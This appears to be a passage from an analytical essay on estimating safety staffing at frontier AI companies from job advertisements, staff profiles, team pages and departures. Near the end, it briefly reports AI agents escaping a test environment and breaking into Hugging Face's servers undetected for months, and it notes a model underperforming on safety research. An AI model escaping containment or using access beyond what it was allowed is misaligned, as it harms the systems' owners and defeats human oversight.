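Security staff may protect the public from a stolen model, a company's commercial secrets from rivals, or both. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs on staff hired to counter spying. Anthropic hired 9 such people in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, while OpenAI's number rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Counting all security work as safety would show a surge in safety hiring at both companies, even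 if neither had hired anyone to study how its models behave.

### What the tallies found

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind for Epoch AI. They collected the data in early March 2026 and found that sales-related roles had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI:

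| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales-related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales-related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Technical help for customers (part of sales-related), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Technical help for customers, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson do not report safety roles separately, and the research figures are a poor substitute. The research category includes work on capabilities and probably excludes policy managers, security engineers and analysts who investigate misuse. Anthropic's safety share could therefore be above or below 12%.

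The growing share of sales roles also makes the share of safety roles harder to interpret. At Anthropic, roles outside sales fell from 83% to 69% of all advertised roles. If safety roles had made up 10% of the total at the start and had kept the same share of non-sales roles, they would have fallen to 8.3% of the total.

Sales roles also distort comparisons with Google DeepMind, which advertises few of them because Google's existing sales staff sell its Gemini models. Leaving them out makes the companies more comparable and raises research's share of open roles from 12% to about 17% at Anthropic and from 7% to about 10% at OpenAI.

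A smaller analysis, the newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, does have a safety category. It was probably written around the start of 2026 and covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its author had Claude Code read the three careers pages, then questioned it about most of the results. Anthropic had the most open safety roles, many of them for engineers on its safeguards team. The author found little safety hiring at DeepMind and concluded that OpenAI was hiring for conventional security but not publicly for its alignment team.

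The post's safety category combines AI safety with trust and safety and security engineering, but the post counts alignment and interpretability, two of the kinds of work most closely associated with AI safety, as research. This matters most for DeepMind, where research made up 36% of open roles. If many of those research roles were in alignment, DeepMind would be doing much more safety hiring than the post suggests.

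The post also found only 7 research vacancies at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson report that OpenAI's 21 chip-development roles were 3% of its total, which implies roughly 700 roles, about 50 of them in research. It seems more likely that the two analyses sorted the same kinds of jobs differently than that OpenAI opened dozens of research jobs in a few weeks. Since two counts of research jobs can differ sevenfold, a difference of two or three safety roles between companies means very little.

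The claim about OpenAI's alignment team also looks doubtful. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a service that tracks companies' job boards, listed an opening for an alignment researcher at OpenAI on 21 August 2026 and showed that it had been posted two years earlier. Unless OpenAI took the advertisement down in between, it was online when the newsletter's author looked.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, runs a board of jobs that it thinks could help reduce the world's biggest problems. In early 2025, its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind, but gave no numbers for either company.

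Staff at 80,000 Hours choose the jobs by hand, which should exclude most irrelevant ones but also means that the trends partly reflect their judgement. They posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, but they had become better at finding jobs. Better searching probably can't explain why OpenAI and DeepMind moved in opposite directions, though a change in the staff's opinion of which jobs at a company are useful could.

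Newer tallies are easy to find because AI tools can sort thousands of advertisements cheaply, but few explain their rules. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, a website with data from May 2026, covers 3,156 roles at 25 companies without explaining how it sorted them. Its numbers aren't good evidence of how much safety hiring Anthropic does. They do show how much the answer can depend on which categories somebody includes:

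| Anthropic roles counted as safety | Number | Share of its open roles |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 18 | 4% |
| The above plus trust and safety | 66 | 15% |
| The above plus legal and compliance | 91 | 21% |

The website groups all 91 roles together and attributes them to the demands of large corporate and government customers. Somebody else could use the same advertisements to argue that Anthropic cares about safety. Advertisements can't show which of these motives a company has, and it may well have both.

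LinkedIn has a far larger collection of vacancies. Its chief executive reported that AI safety vacancies across all companies rose by 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). These vacancies range from technical research to policy, and the examples include child-safety jobs at Anthropic and Google. Vacancies for experts who help customers adopt AI rose by 226% over the same period.

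### Twenty advertisements can mean no growth

The number of safety staff at a company is a stock, and the numbers who join and leave in a period are flows. Job advertisements give a rough idea of how many people the company wants to bring in. They don't show how many have left. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety staff, advertise 20 safety jobs and fill all of them:

| | Company A | Company B |
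|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Leavers | 20 | 0 |
| Hires from advertisements | 20 | 20 |
| Safety staff at the end | 100 | 120 |

The careers pages look identical, but company A has only replaced the people it lost. A company with a serious retention problem might even advertise more safety jobs than a company whose team is growing. The full calculation is:

staff at the end = staff at the start + hires − leavers + transfers in − transfers out

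As described earlier, Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each person who left in 2023, but only two in 2026. If its safety teams had followed the same pattern, 20 hires would have made them larger by about 18 people in 2023 and only 10 in 2026.

When a company is growing quickly, its job advertisements are less likely to be for replacing staff who left. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that Anthropic's workforce grew from 1,929 to 4,747 in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so most of its hires must have filled additional jobs. Its safety teams may not have grown at the same rate.

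Anthropic's research on its own workforce shows how differently stocks and flows can move. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior jobs made up a shrinking share of technical hiring as the company used more AI agents. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, gives the figures from the study:

| | Early 2025 | 2026 |
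|---|---|---|
| Junior share of technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Junior share of technical staff | 21% | 14% |

The junior share of Anthropic's hires fell by two-thirds, while the junior share of its staff fell by one-third, because most of the people it had already hired were still there. Using the 2026 hiring figure to estimate the junior share of staff would have given an answer about a third too low. The share of a company's job advertisements that are for safety roles could mislead in the same way. If it suddenly doubled or halved, the share of staff working on safety would change much more slowly.

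### Advertisements that stay online for years

About half of new American job postings disappear within 28 days, according to MobiusEngine's *What job postings say about work*. Some safety advertisements last far longer. When FirstIn checked OpenAI's 749 open roles in August 2026, the oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years.

FirstIn suggests that a role stays open for months because the company's standards are high, the pay is wrong or nobody wants the job. OpenAI might instead keep a standing advertisement to hire good candidates whenever they apply, and that advertisement might have led to ten hires over three years. If the company had lost interest in the role and forgotten to remove the advertisement, it might have led to none. A tally of advertisements would count one open role in both cases.

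An advertisement's disappearance is also hard to interpret, because a company may remove it after hiring somebody or after cancelling the job. FirstIn therefore lists 55 OpenAI roles as "filled or pulled".

The time that advertisements stay online also affects the total. If hiring is fairly steady, then:

open roles = new advertisements per month × average months online

A company that advertises 10 safety jobs a month and fills each in two months will have about 20 open at any time. If it starts taking four months to fill each job, it will have about 40 open, even though it still advertises 10 a month. Somebody who looked only at the careers page would conclude that safety hiring had doubled, when the jobs were just taking longer to fill.

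Safety jobs may take longer to fill than most because few people have the necessary skills. Suppose a company hires 5 safety staff and 45 others each month. Its safety advertisements stay online for three months and the others for one. The careers page will show 15 safety roles and 45 others, so safety will make up 25% of advertised roles but only 10% of hires.

Counting new advertisements over a whole year avoids this problem, because each one counts once however long it stays online. The method needs a daily archive of the jobs page, since monthly copies would miss many short-lived advertisements. The count also gives too little weight to standing advertisements that lead to many hires, so these are worth listing separately.

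### People who join without an advertisement

Companies fill many safety jobs without advertising them. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but they may not advertise those jobs. A count of advertisements is therefore likely to miss senior jobs in particular.

In January 2025, Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will require as its models become more capable. Karnofsky is a well-known AI safety researcher and philanthropist, and married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic did not announce the hire, but Fortune (2025) reported it after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile.

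People can also join AI companies through fellowships. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists paid programmes for people from outside the usual hiring channels, including an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. A fellow who does well may later get a permanent job without the company ever advertising it.

Staff also move between teams. A company could transfer 30 engineers from product work to safety, or the other way round, without changing its careers page. This is a serious weakness for judging how a company responds to a crisis, because moving existing staff is usually the quickest response.

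AI agents further weaken the link between hiring and effort. By August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Wilmers and colleagues. About a third of the company's machine-learning managers reported hiring fewer people because of AI. If a safety team relies on agents in the same way, it could advertise fewer jobs while doing more research and using more compute.

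### The $555,000 vacancy at OpenAI

Most advertisements for safety jobs attract no publicity, but a few become news. On 27 December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on social media that the company was looking for a head of preparedness. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that the job paid $555,000 a year plus shares. Altman mentioned risks from cyberattacks, biology and AI systems that can improve themselves, and warned that the job would be stressful.

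Aleksander Madry had held the position until 2024, when OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning that was only partly about safety. The advertisement was therefore evidence that OpenAI wanted to fill an important safety position, but not that it was adding one.

OpenAI filled the job within about five weeks. Bloomberg reported that the new head was Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). The hire therefore did not change the total number of safety specialists at the two companies.

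In May 2024, Jan Leike had moved the other way, leaving OpenAI for Anthropic to do what Fortune (2024) called "basically the same job". Other hires do increase the companies' combined safety staff. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from a philanthropic funder to help design Claude's character, though this took a person from an outside organisation that also worked on AI risk.

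The table compares these moves with an invented case, in which a company hires a nuclear scientist who has never worked on AI. It shows the immediate change, before anybody fills the job left behind:

| Person hired | Hiring company | All AI companies | Everyone working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandinaro, from Anthropic to OpenAI | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leike, from OpenAI to Anthropic | +1 | 0 | 0 |
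| Carlsmith, from a funder to Anthropic | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Nuclear scientist from outside AI | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding up safety job advertisements across companies can exaggerate growth even when the companies fill every job, because a company that loses someone to a rival may advertise for a replacement. Suppose one company creates a safety job and hires someone from a second company. The second company hires a replacement from a third, which then hires a new graduate. The three companies have advertised three jobs, but the industry has gained one person, because only the third company hired from outside the field.

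A headcount can understate the effect of a senior appointment. A good head of preparedness might delay a dangerous product or win more staff and compute for the team, which could matter more than twenty junior hires. But outsiders couldn't tell from the advertisement how much authority the new head would have.

### Anthropic's weapons specialists

In 2026, journalists paid particular attention to Anthropic's advertisements for weapons specialists. The headline of Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (17 March 2026) presented a chemical-weapons vacancy as a completed hire, but a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline makes clear that the job was vacant. Anthropic told the BBC that the job resembled others it had already created in sensitive areas. OpenAI was advertising a similar position with a salary of up to $455,000.

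In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted a larger group of vacancies, 32 open roles at Anthropic for people who would prevent misuse of its models involving nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and financial scams. A day later, OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, again described vacancies as hires in its heading. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* went further and described the salaries as money that Anthropic was already spending to prove its sincerity.

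These advertisements are reasonable evidence that Anthropic wants to prevent such misuse, but much weaker evidence that it has increased its effort. Axios doesn't give an earlier count for comparison, and Anthropic told Axios that it regularly hires experts in sensitive fields. Axios also doesn't say whether a job open in several cities was counted once. The 32 roles could be a large expansion or an ordinary month's recruitment.

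Filling all 32 roles would cost little for a company of Anthropic's size. The advertised salary for the nuclear analyst is $245,000 to $285,000. If Anthropic paid all 32 employees the middle of that range, their salaries would total about $8.5 million a year, less than a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Shares and the compute these employees use would add to the cost, but Anthropic could easily afford to hire them whether or not safety was one of its main priorities.

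Still, these jobs may add more to the industry's total safety effort than the preparedness job did. Anthropic wants people with expertise in subjects like nuclear materials and explosives, many of whom presumably don't already work for an AI company. Hiring them would bring new people into AI safety, though some might leave government jobs where they also protected the public from weapons.

Coverage like this also gives a biased sample of safety hiring, because journalists choose vacancies that make good stories. Anthropic told Axios that it names the exact harm in a job title to attract the right candidates. An analyst for "radiological and nuclear harms" makes a better headline than a research engineer, even if the engineer's work would prevent more damage. A company that uses duller titles could be hiring as many people for the same work without attracting press coverage.

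### When a change in advertisements is good evidence

Labour economists also use job advertisements to study how companies adopt AI, typically by counting vacancies that require skills such as machine learning. Their task is easier, partly because they can compare thousands of companies, so one firm's standing advertisements or unusual job titles have little effect on the result. The skills they look for also have fairly standard names. Most employers have no reason to write advertisements that will impress an economist, while a frontier AI company may want to appear careful.

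Anthropic's study allows a rare comparison between a frontier company's job advertisements and its actual hiring. The company's advertisements for junior technical jobs fell especially clearly after December 2025, and junior people's share of technical hires fell too. An outsider following the careers page could have noticed the change months before Anthropic published its figures in October 2026. Advertisements can therefore reveal a large change in a company's hiring, at least when the category is as easy to identify as junior jobs. Safety jobs are harder to identify, and this one case doesn't show that advertisements track safety hiring equally well.

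Advertisements are probably most useful for following one company over several years, using the same rules throughout and counting new advertisements instead of those open on a single day. The count should separate alignment and interpretability, misuse safeguards, trust and safety, and security, so that readers can choose their own definition of safety work. A fall from 12 new alignment advertisements a year to 9 could easily be chance. If the number fell from 40 to 5 while the company kept advertising for other researchers, it would be worth checking staff profiles to see whether the alignment team had stopped growing or had started hiring by invitation.

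## How many people work on safety, judging by staff profiles and team pages?

Two recent estimates of safety staffing at the leading AI companies differ widely. A dataset from September 2025 gives a total of 105 safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Six months later, a Bloomberg columnist estimated that those three companies and xAI had about 373 in total. Hiring probably explains only part of the gap.

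### Where the names come from

To find out who works at a company, outsiders usually start with LinkedIn, where people list their employers, job titles and dates of employment. Data companies such as Revelio Labs collect online profiles in bulk, sort the job titles into standard occupations and adjust the totals for workers who have no profile. These adjustments work best for large groups, such as engineers. A correction based on the average engineer is unreliable for a safety team of only 50 people with unusual titles.

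The team pages that some research groups publish are shorter and more precise, though they can omit new staff and people who prefer not to appear. Author lists show who has worked on published safety research and usually give each person's employer. Staff also mention the size of their team in interviews, talks and online discussions. These statements can be the best evidence available, because the speaker knows which colleagues work on safety.

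### From a profile search to an estimate

Suppose a search finds 1,000 people who name a company as their current employer. The researcher removes 80 who are contractors, investors or former staff, leaving 920. Of these, 50 have job titles that clearly involve safety. Another 120 have ambiguous titles, and the researcher checks them against team pages and author lists and finds 20 more safety staff, for a total of 70.

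The safety share is then 70 out of 920, or 7.6%. Both numbers in a share should come from the same source. If the company says it has 1,200 employees, dividing by that number would give 5.8%, but the official total includes 280 people whom the search missed, and some of them probably work on safety too.

Comparing two lists gives a rough idea of how many safety staff the search missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals that they can't all catch. Suppose author lists contain 50 of the company's safety staff, and 35 of those are also among the 70 found through profiles. The profile search therefore found 70% of the authors. If it found 70% of all safety staff, the true number is 70 / 0.7, or 100. In general:

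estimated total = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both lists

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other, which is doubtful here. An engineer who builds misuse filters may publish nothing and keep a vague profile, while a researcher who wants to be well known will probably appear on both lists. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimate is too low.

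### 373 people on one flight

The most widely repeated figure is a rough estimate from a March 2026 column by Olson. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives it as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

Mentat describes the counting method as undisclosed and notes that the estimate does not define "safety", so nobody can repeat the count next year to check whether the number has risen.

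The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, and many readers will want to compare safety staff only with the people who build the models. The column's figures don't separate out technical staff, so the table below assumes that either 60% or 40% of the 11,000 do technical work. The last column also assumes that 100 of the 373 safety staff have non-technical jobs, such as writing policy, and leaves them out:

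| Staff in the total | Total | Share with all 373 safety staff | Share with 273 technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 11,000 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Technical staff, if 60% of the total | 6,600 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Technical staff, if 40% of the total | 4,400 | 8.5% | 6.2% |

The highest share is more than three times the lowest, even though both describe the same people in the same jobs. The fairest measure is probably technical safety staff as a share of all technical staff. Dividing all 373 safety staff by technical staff alone makes the share too high, because the 373 include policy staff, who are left out of the total.

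An average across four companies can also hide large differences between them. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at roughly 200. If both figures are right and belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have about 170 safety staff. But Mentat gives no source for either figure.

### A count of the whole field

McAleese's 2025 estimate covers everyone working on AI safety at companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. The estimate is about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical work, such as alignment research, and 500 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's equivalent estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

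McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then checked the team page on each one's website, LinkedIn profiles and the people associated with its published work. From these, McAleese estimated by judgement how many full-time equivalent staff (FTEs) each organisation had. The dataset lists about 70 technical organisations and 45 to 49 non-technical ones, depending on the version. It lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 on a new Meta team, plus 10 governance FTEs each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It does not include xAI.

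One reader was surprised by how low McAleese's figures were for technical safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that the figures include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and are based partly on the companies' research agendas and publications. McAleese accepted that they could be too low, because the companies had grown quickly and many other staff might work on safety some of the time. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

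The reader's objection is convincing, at least for Anthropic. The dataset classes Anthropic's 40 FTEs under interpretability, but the company also has alignment and safeguards teams. Estimating staff numbers from publications also makes a team that publishes little seem small.

Other readers pointed to both overcounting and undercounting. The dataset lists 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of advanced AI. A university researcher argued that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations and had missed academics who work on safety without using the label. The researcher expected these omissions to outweigh any overcounting.

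More worryingly, one reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising with each revision. If the revisions are adding people who had been working on safety all along, the current figure is probably too low as well. The reader suggested that the true figure was 50% to 100% higher, which would put the technical total at 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that the new version used a different model of growth, but also that it included more organisations, which supports the reader's point.

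In the new model, each organisation has always been its present size, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety staff even in 2010, when almost nobody there can have worked on safety. In the older model, each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. McAleese conceded to another reader that the new model's figure of about 50 people in 2015 was too high.

The assumption also affects the estimate that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year. If a company's safety team grows from 10 people to 40, the model counts 40 people in every year and records no growth. The trend therefore reflects how quickly people founded new organisations and can't show whether an existing company expanded its safety team.

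### Figures that circulate without a source

Such estimates often lose their qualifications as people repeat them. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) says that everyone in the industry who works to prevent catastrophic harm from AI would fit on one plane, and attributes the conclusion to Olson. But the count of 373 people covers only four companies, and on McAleese's figures the whole field would need about three such flights. The article also says Anthropic has about 1,500 employees, fewer than Revelio Labs estimates it had a year earlier.

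Set side by side, the figures for individual companies show how little some of them rest on:

| Company | Safety staff | Who gives the figure | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 FTEs, technical | McAleese | Publications, team pages, profiles and judgement |
| Google DeepMind | 30 FTEs, technical, and 10 in governance | McAleese | The same |
| Google DeepMind | More than 40 people | A reader of McAleese's estimate | None |
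| OpenAI | 15 FTEs, technical, and 10 in governance | McAleese | The same as for Anthropic |
| OpenAI | About 200 people | Mentat | None |
| xAI | 2 or 3 people | Mentat | None |
| Z.ai | "10+" people | Z.ai | Its own reply to a survey |

The two figures for OpenAI differ eightfold, even with the governance staff included. Both could be right if the larger counts everyone who works on filters, product testing and abuse, and the smaller counts only full-time safety researchers. They could also both be wrong. It is better not to use the figure of 200, however often it appears, until someone gives a source for it.

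A company's own figure is usually better evidence than an outside count, though it may cover only one team, as Z.ai's does. In February 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's Mission Alignment team had six or seven people, but people disagree about whether that team worked on safety at all.

### How profiles mislead

Some staff have no public profile, and this may be more common on safety teams. People who protect a company from spies, for example, have a reason not to advertise where they work. Missing profiles make the count of safety staff too low, but they make the estimated safety share too low only if safety staff are more likely than others to lack a profile.

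Profiles also go out of date. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness, OpenAI's team responsible for catastrophic risks, several weeks before he announced on LinkedIn in spring 2025 that he had changed jobs at the company. During those weeks, anyone who relied on his profile would have counted him as senior safety staff.

New staff can cause a larger error at a fast-growing company. Revelio Labs estimates that Anthropic gained about 235 employees a month in the year to mid-2026. If new employees take two months on average to update their profiles, a search would miss about 470 of them, or a tenth of the workforce. If the safety teams were growing more slowly than the rest of the company, the search would miss a smaller proportion of safety staff than of other staff, and so overstate the safety teams' share.

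People choose their own job titles on these sites. Many researchers at frontier companies call themselves "member of technical staff", whether they make models safer or more capable. Candela's announcement began "I'm an intern!", though he had been a manager since 2009. Others may exaggerate their role in safety, for instance by describing a short project as their whole job.

Vague job titles distort the estimated share of staff who work on safety more than missing profiles do. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff and 900 others, so the true share is 10%. If 30 of the safety staff have no profile, a researcher finds 70 safety staff among 970 people, or 7.2%. If those 30 have profiles with vague titles, the researcher counts them as other staff, giving 70 out of 1,000, or 7%. The difference is small here, but the first error shrinks if other staff also lack profiles. Vague titles among other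 staff don't reduce the second error, because the researcher already counts those people as other staff.

Part-time safety work is a bigger problem. Suppose 20 people work only on safety and another 60 spend a fifth of their time on it. The 60 do as much safety work as 12 full-time staff, so the company has the equivalent of 32 people working on safety full-time. A search by job title would find 20 people, and a list of everyone who had contributed to safety research would have 80. McAleese named this as a weakness of the 2025 estimate.

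Companies also place safety specialists in product teams. An engineer who adds safeguards to a coding tool may have the same title and manager as the engineers who add features. This could be better for safety, because the specialist can influence the product early, but it makes safety staff harder to find.

Contractors and outside organisations also do some of the work. OpenAI brought in the nonprofit METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform, in July 2026. Anthropic hired METR to investigate incidents involving its own models. METR's investigators don't appear on either company's staff list. People a company pays by the hour to attack its models or grade their answers are even harder to count, because they may work for an intermediary.

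### Teams that dissolve on paper

Departures and reorganisations are easier to observe than a team's size, because employees announce them and journalists report on them. OpenAI's history shows that they need careful interpretation. Jan Leike, a leader of its Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI had left.

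Kokotajlo's estimate is unusually useful because it includes how many people were there before the departures, while most reports name those who left and give no total. But Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and decided which staff to count, and his estimate didn't account for anyone OpenAI might hire later. The people who left may also have stayed in the field. In May 2024 Fortune suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic attract researchers.

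The next case depends on a team's name. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". A repost of TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* instead describes this as the end of the "Alignment team", and quotes a job advertisement about making AI follow human intent even in high-stakes situations, which is alignment research in the usual sense.

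According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the team differently, as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI said the members had moved to similar work elsewhere in the company and that such reorganisations were routine. The website Ftrain quotes the same TechCrunch article with different wording, which gives the team's purpose as communicating OpenAI's mission.

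OpenAI's description fits Platformer's report that the company created the team to promote its stated mission. The advertisement that TechCrunch quoted was probably for a separate team with a similar name. If so, anyone who counted the change as a loss of seven alignment researchers would have been wrong about what those people worked on and whether they had left. The change could still be a loss if the team had been reminding colleagues of commitments they would rather forget.

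A larger reorganisation followed. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

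The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Both describe senior staff in charge of separate risks, and TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job. According to TNW, specialists who sit with the engineers may have more influence, but no single team is then clearly responsible for raising the alarm. A headcount based on team pages might fall to zero after such a change, while a count of individual staff would stay the same. Neither count would show whether the company had become better or worse at stopping a dangerous release.

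### Departures and ordinary turnover

Any large company loses some staff every month. Tech Brew (2026) makes this point about a series of exits in February 2026, but still sees so many prominent exits in a short time as a sign of a deeper ethical problem. If a company has 200 safety staff and 12% leave each year, an average of two will leave each month without any crisis. Five departures in three months would therefore be slightly below normal.

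The departures of OpenAI leaders in 2026 are harder to explain this way. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) had listed four by mid-August: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Achiam; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. If OpenAI had ten people of that rank in safety and related work, and 12% left each year, we would expect one departure in about ten months.

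Even this may be better evidence about OpenAI's management than about safety. TNW cites a count of twelve executives who had left the company that year, including its chief operating officer and its head of applications. OpenAI said it was reorganising to streamline the company before selling shares to the public. Profile data could help show whether safety staff were leaving at an unusual rate, by allowing a comparison with other staff of the same rank.

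Staff members' reasons for leaving can be more informative than the number who leave. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises an essay in which Robinson wrote that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. Robinson told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture at OpenAI was broken. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

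Robinson's complaint is about time and authority, which a headcount can't measure. A safety team could double in size and still have too few days to test each model. But people who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff, and employees who think the company is doing well have less reason to write essays about it.

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the reason given was how he had communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

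Outsiders don't know what information the three shared, so they can't settle the dispute. Either way, the number of safety staff fell by three. The damage could be much greater than the loss of three jobs if the researchers are right that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to raise concerns, but OpenAI could hire three replacements and lose little if its account is right.

### A safety resignation from outside the safety team

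The most widely read resignation of the year came from a researcher who did not work on safety. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Coxon had spent three years at the two companies doing capabilities research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text.

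Coxon's departure therefore left the number of safety staff at Anthropic unchanged and very slightly raised their share of the workforce. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Speaking personally, Hubinger said that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI far smarter than people. Hubinger stayed at the company, so a count of departures would not include this warning about the state of the research.

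Many more people care about safety than work on it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that more than 1,000 employees backed a petition on "pacing the frontier", nearly three times Olson's count of safety staff. Curi also describes researchers who pushed OpenAI towards supporting regulation. Such people can influence how carefully a company acts, but a profile search would count most of them as capabilities staff.

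The table compares what somebody might conclude from the headlines with what happened to the number of safety staff:

| Event in 2026 | Apparent loss of safety staff | Likely loss of safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dissolves Mission Alignment | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI reorganises Preparedness | The whole team | 0 |
| Robinson resigns from OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI fires three researchers | 3 | 3 |
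| Coxon resigns from Anthropic | 1 | 0 |

None of these figures includes people who joined in the same months. New staff rarely announce it widely when they join, so anyone who follows a company through the news will see far more departures than arrivals.

### When AI agents do the research

A headcount measures only human labour, but AI agents at Anthropic already work far more hours than employees do. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) names a METR report on the acceleration of AI research and development as one of the week's biggest stories.

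If safety staff and other staff used agents equally, safety's share of the labour would still equal its share of the people. They may not. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and 950 other technical staff, and measure the work of agents by the number of extra people it would take to do it. In one case, agents add the work of one extra person for each safety researcher and four for everyone else. In the other case, the numbers are reversed:

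| | Safety | Other | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| People and agents, if other staff get more from agents | 100 | 4,750 | 2% |
| People and agents, if safety staff get more from agents | 250 | 1,900 | 12% |

The general formula is:

safety share of labour = s(1 + a) / [s(1 + a) + (1 − s)(1 + b)]

Here s is the share of staff who work on safety, a is the agent labour per safety researcher and b is the agent labour per employee outside safety. We can estimate s from profiles, but they contain no information about a or b.

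There is some reason to think a is smaller than b. Agents are easiest to use where a computer can score the result, such as making a program run faster. Much safety research involves checking whether a model is hiding something, which is harder to score. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. An hour of such a model's time would add less to safety research than to other work, and safety staff might have to spend time checking its work.

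A safety team with plenty of compute could now do far more than its size suggests. If a company kept its team at 50 people for two years but gave it ten times as many AI agents, it could truthfully say that its safety effort had grown, yet staff profiles would show no change. If it instead hired 50 more people and gave them hardly any compute, profiles would show that the team had doubled.

Agents also change how much safety work a company needs. If its 1,000 employees go from directing 10 agents each to directing 40, its 50 safety researchers are still 5% of the staff, but the number of agents per safety researcher rises from 200 to 800. The Hugging Face attack began with agents that escaped from a test environment, and TNW writes that this went on for months before anyone caught it. For this kind of risk, the number of agents per safety researcher may matter more than the share of staff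 who work on safety, and outsiders would need the company's own records to count the agents.

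## How do the proxies compare with figures the companies have released?

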